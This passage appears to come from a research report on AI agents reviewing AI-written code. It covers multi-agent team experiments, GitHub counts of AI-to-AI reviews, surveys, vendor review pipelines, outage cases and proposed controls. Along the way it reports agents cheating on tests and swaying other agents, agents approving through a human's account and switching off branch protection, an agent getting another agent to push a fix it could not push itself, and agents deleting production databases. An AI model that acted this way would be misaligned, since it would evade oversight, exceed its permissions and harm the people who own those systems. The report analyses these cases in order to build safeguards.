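Conclusions can spread through discussion as well as through code. A panel of review agents that discusses a change may agree on a wrong conclusion even when one member knows it is wrong.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested teams of AI agents with exercises that psychologists use on human teams. In one exercise, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire. One agent, the expert, received the reasoning behind the US Coast Guard's ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was 56% higher than the expert's when it worked alone. Telling the team who the expert was did not help, and its error was still 59% higher than the expert's. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

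In the transcripts, the other agents often treated the expert's ranking as one opinion among several and proposed a compromise, which may explain why teams fell short of their expert. Teams that compromised more did worse on two of the three exercises, and those that deferred to the expert did better. Larger teams also fell further short of their expert. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are old and small, so current models may defer more readily.

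Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of stronger models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who is strongest on each question | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
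| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The main result, a shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1%, compares the team with the last column, which assumes that someone always picks the member with the right answer. The team was clearly worse than the best single model only in mathematics. With a hint about whom to trust on each question, the team beat that model on four of the five benchmarks. But a review panel rarely gets such a hint, because a panel that knew which reviewer was right about a change would not need the others.

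Code can't implement a compromise between "more than €100" and "€100 or more", so a panel would have to compromise on something else, such as severity. If one reviewer called the wrong limit critical and three saw no problem, the panel might report it as a minor issue that doesn't block the merge.

The same habit can also protect a team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the team's result hardly suffered. This seems to conflict with Vaid's experiments, where a single cheating agent could sway nearly all the others. A likely explanation is that the saboteur could offer only an opinion, while the cheater could show code passing a test that honest agents kept failing.

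### The popularity trap

A system can avoid discussion between agents by collecting independently written programs and choosing the one most similar to the others. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) found that this fails when models tend to produce similar wrong answers.

Researchers asked ten small open models to repair 525 bugs from real Java projects in the Defects4J collection. Each model wrote ten candidate repairs per bug, giving 100 candidates, but the researchers limited testing to ten of them. A bug counted as solved if at least one of those ten passed the project's tests. At least one model had a passing repair for 205 bugs, so no selection method could solve more than that.

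| How the ten candidates were chosen | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
| The ten most similar to all the others | 25 |
| One from each model | 97 |
| All ten from the best single model | 112 |
| Ten chosen to differ from one another | 164 |

Choosing the programs most similar to one another solved less than a quarter as many bugs as the best model did alone. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the popularity trap. They measured how alike the programs looked rather than whether they gave the same outputs, so the method is not quite a majority vote. Testing ten near-copies of one program also wastes nine of the ten tests, which would hurt results even if the popular answer were often right.

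The diversity method starts with the most typical and the least typical candidate, then keeps adding the one that differs most from those already chosen. On both repair benchmarks, it did better than taking one candidate from each model. On a third benchmark, which used programming contest problems, it did slightly worse using all ten models, solving 160 instead of 169.

Diversity widens the range of programs to select from, but the selection is only as good as the tests. If the shop's test wrongly requires €100 for a €100 order, a more varied set of candidates is more likely to include an incorrect program that passes.

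### When discussion and voting help

Later work by some of the same researchers shows that agent teams can do much better than their best member. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), three models used 15 practice problems to develop ways of working together, such as who speaks when and who checks whose argument. The team then averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, while its strongest member scored 48.8% alone and 58.7% when given about as much computing as the team. On average, at least one member found the right answer independently on only 59.0% of the problems, so some of the team's correct answers came from the exchange itself. In one case, all three models started with the wrong answer. One supplied the main idea but miscounted, another corrected the count, and the third checked the result.

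A second team did less well on knowledge and logic questions. It produced at least one correct solution for 87.9% of them but chose a correct final answer for only 72.8%. Across benchmarks, the teams gained most where they could tell correct written reasoning from incorrect, with a correlation of 0.90, though from only eight benchmarks.

This helps reconcile the two studies. An agent with the right proof can show it to the others, but an agent that knows only that the Coast Guard ranks an item highly needs the others to take its word. The structure of the discussion may also matter, since the earlier teams had no assigned roles and the later ones had practised theirs. Discussion may also add less than it seems to. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues cite research in which choosing among agents' first answers recovered much of the gain from debate, while further rounds could suppress a correct minority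 view.

Voting works best when the voters have not seen each other's answers and tend to make different mistakes. In the coding-agent version of Knight and Leveson's experiment, for example, three programs outvoted one very bad one. The kind of task matters too. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) cites evidence that teams tend to improve results on work that divides into parallel parts and can worsen them on steps that depend closely on one another.

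In code review, a reviewer who objects to the discount limit can quote the owner's request and run the code, which gives the others good reason to change their minds. A reviewer who only suspects that a retry rule is wrong has little evidence to show, and a panel could easily talk it out of the objection. Vaid's faulty tests are a harder case because the agents' way of demonstrating that a program worked favoured cheating.

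## How common AI review of AI code is and what harm is documented

Experiments can show that agents share blind spots and copy each other's cheating, but they can't show how many real code changes depend on one agent checking another's work, or how often those changes cause damage. Public GitHub records give a partial count of such changes. Damage is much harder to count, because someone would need to know who wrote, reviewed and approved the change behind each failure.

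### Agents on both sides of a pull request

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Niruthiha Selvanayagam and Taher Ghaleb searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to April 2026 for pull requests with an AI agent as both author and reviewer. They identified agents either by fixed text the agent leaves, such as the line in which Claude Code credits Claude as a co-author, or by an account that only the vendor controls, such as the one belonging to the review bot CodeRabbit. They did not accept a branch name beginning with "codex/" by itself, because anyone can choose that name. These rules removed 38% of the 4.56 million candidates and left 2.83 million agent-written pull requests.

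Of these pull requests, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Each figure includes the 4,773 that had both kinds of review. The practice grew from fewer than 100 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

| Agent that wrote the change | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by another product |
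|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 |

Copilot's reviews of its own work make up 80% of the same-product group, so the group's total largely reflects one product's workflow. The figures for Claude Code are probably out of date, because Anthropic introduced a review service in March 2026, a few weeks before the data collection ended.

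The product's name also doesn't identify the model. Copilot can run models from several companies, so when Copilot reviews its own code, a GPT model may be checking code written by Claude. Different products can also run the same model, so a "cross-product" review may be a model checking code it wrote. Public records rarely name the model, so these counts don't show how many reviews are likely to have correlated errors.

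Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only AI reviews, so their data do not show whether a person also read the changes. They did not link the reviews to later merges, reverts or defects either.

The counts are certainly too low because they leave out private repositories and agents without a recognisable signature. At Bashi AI, most of the pull requests associated with agents had no marker. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day as of October 2025. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data contain only about 43,000 agent-written pull requests reviewed by the same tool over the whole period. Human-written changes explain some of the difference, but a lot of AI review probably happens where outside researchers can't see it. The 8.8% could be wrong in either direction,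 since the method misses AI authors more often than AI reviewers.

The first AI review usually arrived within minutes. The median wait was 4.7 minutes when the product that wrote the code also reviewed it, and 1.2 minutes when a different product did. Copilot, which dominates the same-product group, is a slower reviewer, with a median of 17.7 minutes, and only 32% of same-product reviews had usable timestamps. The difference therefore doesn't show that products review their own code more carefully. A person who opens one of these pull requests an hour later will often find an AI's comments already there, which could affect what they look for.

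### What developers report

Surveys can cover companies whose code is private. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe for the *LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026*. 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% gave both answers, so the 47% does not measure how many organisations have stopped reading the code.

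The human review may be fairly shallow. Asked how well they understand the code they review, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. Most respondents (74%) always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags, but this check catches only false alarms and won't find defects the AI missed.

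CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that review is a bottleneck. The 47% is a share of respondents, so an organisation where agents review a few of their own changes counts as much as one where they review everything. "Rely on" could also describe an extra check or the only one. The figure therefore doesn't contradict the 8.8% from GitHub, which is a share of pull requests.

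AI review doesn't seem to have eased the load on human reviewers. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may have been the most eager to adopt AI review. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, cite a company where AI tools roughly doubled the number of pull requests per engineer. Automated review overtook human review there, but the load on each remaining human reviewer also roughly doubled.

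### How often developers act on AI comments

The number of AI reviews would be a poor measure of how much checking takes place if developers ignored most AI comments. OpenAI has published some of the most direct figures on how often comments lead to changes. Trębacz and colleagues report that its AI reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

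Other products may do worse. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research in which developers accepted only a minority of CodeRabbit's suggestions, and other studies in which developers adopted AI suggestions far less often than human ones. But developers can have good reasons to ignore a correct comment. In a study at the telecoms company Ericsson, which Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite, developers rated 96% of 206 AI findings as correct, but only 69% of those as important enough to fix.

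Adoption is also a poor measure of accuracy. Authors sometimes act on bad comments, as the two Claude models did when they edited pull requests that had nothing to fix. When an agent wrote the change, an adopted comment may show only that two agents agreed. Adoption rates leave out missed defects, so a reviewer that flagged one obvious bug and missed nine others would have a perfect rate if the author acted on that one comment.

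After Anthropic introduced its Code Review agents internally, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This share doesn't measure how many defects reviewers still miss.

### How Anthropic reviews code that Claude writes

According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. Changes to Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. In a conversation published by the programmer Simon Willison, an Anthropic employee said that an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that people instruct through chat channels, lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests.

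A typical change to Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. **Before the pull request.** Claude runs the tests and builds the program, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session.
2. **Automated review.** The required checks run, several agents look for bugs, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate security review follows, and open findings from either review block the merge.
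3. **Approval.** A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. **Merge and release.** A merge queue reruns the checks on the latest code. Anthropic's employees then use the new version before the company releases it gradually.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. If it succeeds, a change could merge without anyone looking at it except the person who asked for it. The team tracks its revert and incident rates to see whether it has reduced human involvement too much.

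The reported results so far are good. From June to September, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. But if merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%. The revert rate also leaves out unnoticed bugs and bugs the team fixes with a new change instead of a revert. These results reflect the whole process, including its tests and staged releases, so they don't show how much the AI reviewers contributed.

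The team has also described some problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink, according to paddo's *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026). Such a limit is useful because each round of fixes can introduce new bugs for the next round to find.

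The developer who blogs as paddo has a different objection, that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's own projects, other companies' models did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. This fits the evidence for mixing vendors but is weak support. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request produced 12 of the 29 serious results. Some code changed between the two reviews, and Claude itself judged which findings were valid. paddo also doesn't report what a second Claude review would have found, so part of the gain may have come from reviewing the code a second time.

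Anthropic now sells much of this process as Claude Ship. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains the `/ship` command, which lets individual developers try it. The command commits the developer's unfinished changes, opens a pull request in the developer's name, reviews the code and fixes the findings it judges valid. It then watches the pull request for up to seven days, repairing failed tests and responding to comments. A missed defect could therefore pass through several steps with Claude deciding at each one. As a safeguard, the command does not commit files that set rules for agents or for GitHub, so a person has to add those separately.

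Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) warns that the product may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's product page, teams can first run the product's approval agent in observe mode, where it posts decisions but approves nothing, and enforce its decisions once they match the reviewers'. This is sensible, but if the agent and the reviewers both overlook an error, such as a wrong discount limit, observe mode will record a match.

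### How OpenAI's reviewer decides when to speak

OpenAI also reviews every internal pull request automatically. Trębacz and colleagues wanted engineers to trust the reviewer, so they trained it to avoid false alarms, even if this meant missing some bugs. They weigh the value of a comment like this:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, a comment takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. A comment is worth making only if it has at least a 31% chance of being right, so the reviewer should stay silent about a suspicion that has a 25% chance of being right. This may well be the best use of engineers' time, but it means a review without comments is not evidence that the reviewer had no doubts.

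OpenAI's coding agent and code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, but has no clean, direct way to measure this. Instead, it compares how often authors act on the reviewer's comments, which is 46% of the time for agent-written code and 53% for human-written code. OpenAI considers these rates similar enough to be reassuring. In a separate test, the reviewer found bugs consistently less often in agent-written code than in human-written code. That test included only bugs people had already identified, so it could not reveal defects that both the model and people had missed.

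Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. They also report that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes later, but they give no figure.

The reviewer they describe leaves comments. By September 2026, OpenAI had let an AI block its engineers' code, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a news digest that credits The New Stack. The digest gives no figures on how often the AI blocks changes or is wrong. Blocking makes a correct finding harder to ignore, but it also makes a false alarm more disruptive and doesn't catch the bugs the reviewer misses.

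Other organisations are also automating code approval. Meta's RADAR system merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its maintainers.

### What caused the outages of November 2026?

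*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) recounts major outages at seven organisations within five days in November 2026. AI agents were writing a lot of new code, but Microsoft stated that they had nothing to do with its outage, which disrupted Outlook and Teams for almost 24 hours.

Microsoft's initial report traces the failure to July, when the company released a fix for the gateway servers in front of Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug that could make a server lock up under a certain kind of load, but that load did not occur for more than three months. On 13 November, Teams switched to a gateway it shares with the email service Exchange. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service for another reason. When peak hours began in the US, servers started to lock up, and the system moved their users to the remaining servers, which became overloaded.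 Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding.

The delay shows why it is hard to link an outage to how a team reviewed its code. Someone who checked only that day's changes would have missed the faulty fix, and a team measuring its reverts from June to September would have counted the fix as a success. The bug caused the outage only in combination with a shared gateway, missing capacity and heavy traffic. Woodruff goes further than Microsoft's statement about agents, adding that people had written, reviewed and tested the software that failed.

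On the same day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded departures across the country for more than four hours. The agency said a flood of connection attempts had made old network equipment unstable, and that it had no sign of an attack. Nothing in this account connects the failure with agent-written code, but the agency was still investigating the root cause days later.

The *Financial Times* linked Amazon's retail outages of March 2026 to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon issued a correction stating that none of the outages resulted from AI-written code. An independent assessment would require Amazon's internal records of the changes and their reviews.

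In two other cases, an agent clearly did the damage. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. In April 2026, another agent deleted a start-up's production database and all its volume backups in nine seconds with a single command. Woodruff mentions no pull request or review agent in either case, so these cases are evidence of what can happen when an agent has direct access to live systems, not of one agent wrongly approving another's change.

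None of these cases shows that an agent-written change passed an agent's review and then caused harm. Woodruff, who argues that unreviewed AI code is a growing danger, concedes that critics can fairly say nobody has yet tied a specific outage to AI-written code. The four changes that Bashi AI's script merged after misreading their test results come closer, but they caused no documented harm.

### What the field data can say about harm

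Broad statistics suggest that heavy use of AI can come with more failures. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high AI adoption, incidents per pull request more than tripled, merges without any review rose by 31%, and time spent in review increased more than fivefold. The extra incidents could therefore come from faulty AI code, missing reviews, overworked reviewers or something else that changed at the same time. The data don't separate changes reviewed by agents from those reviewed by people or by nobody.

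Outage counts similarly don't show whether AI agents are responsible. Woodruff cites a tracker that lists 63 significant outages at four large cloud providers since 2020. Nineteen were in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year from 2020 to 2025. Most of the outages began with a change. Agents produce more changes, so they could plausibly be contributing, but the tracker doesn't identify who wrote or reviewed the changes that led to outages. More demand for computing or more complete reporting could also raise the count.

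These figures are compatible with Anthropic's falling revert rate. A team with staged releases, fast rollback and several layers of tests may handle agent-written code well, while a team that produces more code and reviews less of it does badly. Neither result shows how often one agent's approval of another's work causes harm. Even the low rate of semantic conflicts in the STALE benchmark covers only changes that a careful project had already merged.

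To estimate how often harm occurs, researchers would need to know which models wrote and reviewed each change, whether a person read the final revision, and whether the change later caused an incident or needed a repair. They would also need similar changes reviewed by people for comparison. Few companies seem likely to have all of this data. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said they track no review metrics.

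A large company could learn more by randomly assigning similar low-risk changes to review by agents alone or by agents and a person, then comparing the failures. If one change in 1,000 causes an incident when a person is involved and two in 1,000 do when agents review alone, a standard calculation gives about 23,500 changes per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's main repository receives that many changes in two days, while Bashi AI would need more than 14 years at its recent pace. Either company would then have to monitor the changes for months, because a bug like Microsoft's can stay hidden that long.

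## Controls that keep checks independent and approvals meaningful

Nobody has measured how often one agent's approval of another's work causes harm, so teams have to choose safeguards on weaker evidence. Most of these safeguards are platform settings or release practices that predate coding agents. Many are easy to turn on, but few teams have published results from using them with agents.

### Who can approve a change

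An agent that has its own account, and no access to anyone else's, can't leave approvals in a person's name. On GitHub, a team can register each agent as an app with its own name and permissions instead of letting it use a developer's login. At Bashi AI, agents submitted 71 approvals through the technical lead's account. Registering the agents as apps would have shown that those approvals came from agents. Manji recommends this approach and mentions another project that adopted it in October 2026, but Bashi AI had not yet tried it.

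Separate accounts don't determine whose approval counts, because on GitHub an app with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Manji therefore proposes adding a code-owners file, which names who is responsible for each part of the repository. If the file lists only people and branch protection requires a code owner's approval, agents can still write, comment and merge, but their approvals don't meet the requirement. The shop could name its lead developer as owner of the pricing code. The developer's approval still wouldn't show that they had read the discount rule, and they could give an agent their login again. Manji suggests that teams write down what an approval means, because it need not mean that someone read every line.

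GitHub also has a setting that requires the most recent push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. Suppose an engineer opens the pull request for the discount rule, and an agent using the lead developer's account pushes a correction and then approves the result. The change meets the usual rule because its author and approver are different accounts, but only the account that pushed the correction has approved it. With the setting on, a third account would have to approve it. The setting compares accounts, so agents with separate accounts could satisfy it by approving each other's pushes unless the team also requires approval from a human code owner. On some of the 71 changes, Manji's account had made the last push, a routine update from main. He did not test whether GitHub would have treated such an update as a push that needs approval.

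These rules don't help if an agent can switch them off, as agents did at Bashi AI. Only human accounts should be able to change branch protection, and the team should log every change with its author and reason. Agents should not be able to edit the log because, as Manji points out, a record an agent can write itself is not independent evidence. People with administrator rights could still suspend the rules in an emergency, but the log would show that they did.

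What an agent can do also depends on which other agents it can reach. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes an Anthropic agent that investigates production alerts. It can read logs, write documents and post messages, but can't release a fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent on Slack to push the fix. A human review step caught the request. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, concludes that teams should limit what agents can access and do, rather than rely on the instructions they give them.

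Manji's checklist includes most of these controls, but Bashi AI had only one of the eight items in place during the study.

| Item | Failure it addresses | Status at Bashi AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate agent identities, human code owners, and protection settings that only people can change | Agents approve as people or switch off the rules | Proposed |
| 2. Someone else approves the latest push | The last edit has no second approver | Proposed |
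| 3. Every review and merge message names the agent session | Nobody can trace who acted | Proposed |
| 4. The team decides which branches need protection | Changes merge on outdated approvals outside main | Proposed |
| 5. Merge scripts read the required check on the exact revision | A failed check counts as a pass | In place |
| 6. A scheduled test recomputes the evidence for every merge | Merges get around the protection unnoticed | Run once, for the study |
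| 7. A log records every change to the protection | Exceptions disappear from view | Proposed |
| 8. The team regularly asks reviewers what they read | An approval's meaning is unclear | Proposed as a routine |

Bashi AI adopted the fifth item after its merge script misread failed checks. Branch protection was back on by 3 October, so the script may have contributed little to the clean record since then. Agents were still using the lead's account three days after the study period. The company planned to adopt the first four items before its audit.

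### Approvals that lapse when the code changes

An agent can merge a different revision from the one a human code owner approved. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to prevent this at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. Its design started from six failures that kept recurring in long-running agent work.

| Failure | What it could look like in the web shop | Response |
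|---|---|---|
| Context drift | The code changes after a reviewer approves it | The approval lapses |
| Authority drift | An agent with a pricing task edits another agent's branch | Each agent has a list of forbidden actions |
| Self-attested completion | An agent reports a release as live because the server accepted its request | A separate source confirms which version is running |
| Duplicate effects | A restarted agent opens the same pull request twice | The agent first looks for an existing result |
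| Correlated review | The reviewer restates the author's conclusion | The reviewer reads the plan, code and test results directly |
| Conversation loss | A decision disappears when a session ends | Agents keep their records on GitHub |

Each agent's job, or "loop", has a contract that specifies what triggers it, which sources the agent must reload, what the agent may and may not do, what evidence shows success, and when the agent must stop and what it must record. MewDesign has five loops, for planning, building, review, test releases and reconciling the records after a production release. The planning agent can't approve its own plan, and no agent may merge into the production branch or release to customers.

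Each human approval is a receipt *r* for one action. If H is the current revision, the receipt is valid only if:

trusted(r) ∧ target(r) ∧ version(r) = H ∧ allowed(r) ∧ unused(r) ∧ fresh(r)

The symbol ∧ means "and". A trusted account must have approved this kind of action, for this work item and environment, on exactly this revision, and the receipt must be unused and unexpired. If an agent changes one character, H changes and the approval is void, even though the pull request keeps its name and number. Likewise, a test pass on one revision can't support the release of another.

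GitHub can do part of this by withdrawing approvals when the code changes. In 2023 it extended this to changes in the merge base, the latest revision that the two branches share, because the reviewer may have read a comparison that no longer matches what will be merged (*Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*, 2023). GitHub keeps the approval in most cases where the update brings in nothing new. MewDesign's receipts are stricter because they also expire after one use, and permission to release to the test environment never covers production.

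Pang and colleagues trace one change through this process. The system did not accept a reply to the plan that contained the approval phrase plus extra text. The building agent started two hours later, after a reply containing only the approval phrase. The system would also refuse a conditional approval of the discount rule, which GitHub would count as a full approval. Later that day, while the change was running in the test environment, a review led to a new revision, which cancelled the earlier approval and evidence. The review agent then found that the passing tests were for an earlier state of the target branch, and it stopped instead of reusing them.

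This shows that the design can work, but not how reliably. Pang and colleagues examined 50 records from three days in July 2026. Five pull requests reached the test-release stage; three went ahead and two stopped before merging. The system's main designer did the analysis, which didn't compare the system with another way of working. The code can still change in the moment between an agent's check and its action. MewDesign's agents also write through an account that a person owns, so you can't reliably tell from the records whether an approval came from a person or an agent. Manji's approvals had the same weakness, which a receipt for the exact revision doesn't fix.

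### Reviewers who consult something outside the change

An approval from the right person for the right revision can still rest on a poor review, for example because the reviewer read only what the author wrote. The remedy is to give the reviewer another source of information, such as the original request, real data, the running program or the code that depends on the change.

Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered most when they did this. *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, offers some support, since the reviewers often missed defects that depended on the software's environment or on other components. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a security flaw of this kind in the program Wasmtime. A change made one function expect a different kind of table number, but an unchanged caller elsewhere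 still passed the old kind. A reviewer had to find that caller to see the problem.

Coding agents usually discard their reasoning once the code is finished. Osmani suggests asking them to attach a short log of what they were trying to do and which options they rejected. This could help a reviewer recover the intent behind a change, but the agent that wrote the code also writes the log, so the log can repeat the same misreading of the task.

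Anthropic connects its review agents to past incidents and earlier decisions. Clinton estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If that estimate is right, the checks are useful but would still have missed about two thirds of those bugs.

### Releasing a change gradually

Some defects will get past every check. A team can limit the damage by releasing a change to a small share of customers first, known as a canary release, and restoring the previous version if errors rise. Meta already released code this way before it let AI approve changes, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). Meta also makes automatically approved changes from bots wait for a set period before they merge, so that a person can still reject them.

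None of the studies described here measures how much staged release contributes by itself. Staged release works best for failures that appear quickly and that someone is monitoring for. The wrong discount limit wouldn't crash anything and would affect only orders of exactly €100, so the shop would have to compare actual prices with expected ones to notice it. Microsoft's gateway bug stayed hidden for more than three months. Restoring the old code doesn't refund customers or bring back deleted data, so those need their own recovery plans.

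### A review method that did not find more bugs

Teams can also try to improve reviews by giving agents a detailed procedure. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) tested a protocol that told a Claude model to examine design, security, interfaces and maintainability, then challenge its own findings. For comparison, the same model received a short, unstructured request to find all design and security defects. A quality engineer had already listed eight problems in the five files under review.

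In the first run, the review using the protocol fully identified two of the eight problems (25%), and the review using an unstructured request identified none. But both reviews were done in the same session, and the grader knew which was which. Kwon repeated the test three times in separate sessions, with a grader who did not know which method had produced each review. The protocol reviews found 6 of 24 problems and the unstructured reviews found 5 of 24. The protocol's initial lead had come from two problems, both of which the unstructured reviews now found.

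Kwon then ran a larger test of 184 reviews, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. When partial finds counted, the protocol, which is about 54 kilobytes long, scored 7.3 percentage points lower than a single-sentence instruction. When only full finds counted, the protocol scored 6.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance, while a larger model beat a smaller one by 16.7 points. The test doesn't separate the effect of the protocol's structure from that of its length, and only about 12 of the 16 defects in the test were informative. Even so, a company that had adopted the protocol after the first run would have added work to every review with no good evidence that it caught more bugs.

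Counting useful comments cannot replace this kind of test. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects.

### Measuring the joint miss rate with 100 defects

A team can find out how often its own checks miss the same defect by giving them changes whose defects it already knows:

1. **Collect 100 different defects.** Bugs that once reached customers are especially valuable, because the team's checks have already missed them. Planted defects can fill the gaps. Each defect goes into its own change, in a copy of the repository that can't release anything.
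2. **Add changes without the defect.** Yang and colleagues paired each flawed change with a repaired version. Otherwise a reviewer that objects to everything would get a perfect score.
3. **Run every checker on every change.** A normal pipeline stops when a test fails, but here the reviewer must also examine the changes that the tests have already caught.
4. **Record who finds what.** A find should count only if the checker identifies the actual defect. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues recorded, the agent had commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. If a wrong objection would still block the merge, the team can record that separately.
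5. **Compare the overlap with the product.** The team counts the defects that every checker missed and compares that share with the product of the separate miss rates.

Suppose the shop does this with its tests and one review agent:

| | Agent finds it | Agent misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find it | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Tests miss it | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 100 defects, the tests miss 40 and the agent misses 30. If their misses were independent, 12 defects (0.40 × 0.30 = 12%) would get past both. The measured number is 24, twice as many. The agent catches 70% of all the defects but only 40% of those the tests miss (16 of 40).

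The shop can use the 24 defects that its first two checks missed to choose a third checker. Suppose a second review agent misses 35 of the 100 defects, including 18 of those 24, and a person who knows the shop's prices misses 50, including 12 of the 24. Multiplying the three checks' miss rates predicts that 4.2% of defects would get past all three with the agent, and 6% with the person. The measured rates are 18% with the agent and 12% with the person, so the person is the better addition despite missing more defects overall. The difference of six defects could still be luck, and the shop would need to test both checkers on more defects that its first two checks miss to be confident.

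A hundred defects give only a rough estimate. If 24 are joint misses, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 17% to 33%. With far fewer defects, the estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a checker found 10 of 12 planted defects, which gives a 95% interval of 55% to 95% for its detection rate.

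A team comparing review setups on a fixed budget should add new defects before it adds more runs on the same ones. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran several setups three times on each of eight planted defects. One setup found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24, a statistically significant difference if all the runs were independent (p = 0.017). But repeated runs on one defect usually gave the same result, and once Kwon allowed for this, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.0625).

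Yang and colleagues in effect made this measurement on a larger scale, using 265 code changes that introduced real security flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. All eight missed the same 23 flaws (8.7%), whereas fewer than one would be expected to escape them all if their misses were independent.

Comparing only what reviewers flag can make them seem more independent than they are. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four review tools on 146 pull requests and found that 93.4% of the 617 flagged locations were each flagged by only one tool. The tools clearly comment on different things, but without a list of known defects, nobody can count what all four missed.

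The result from known defects is probably still too optimistic, because undiscovered defects tend to be harder to find. It also goes out of date when a vendor changes its model. Anthropic tests new AI reviewers before trusting them. According to Clinton, a person must first approve their comments, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them.

### Do people still need to review the code?

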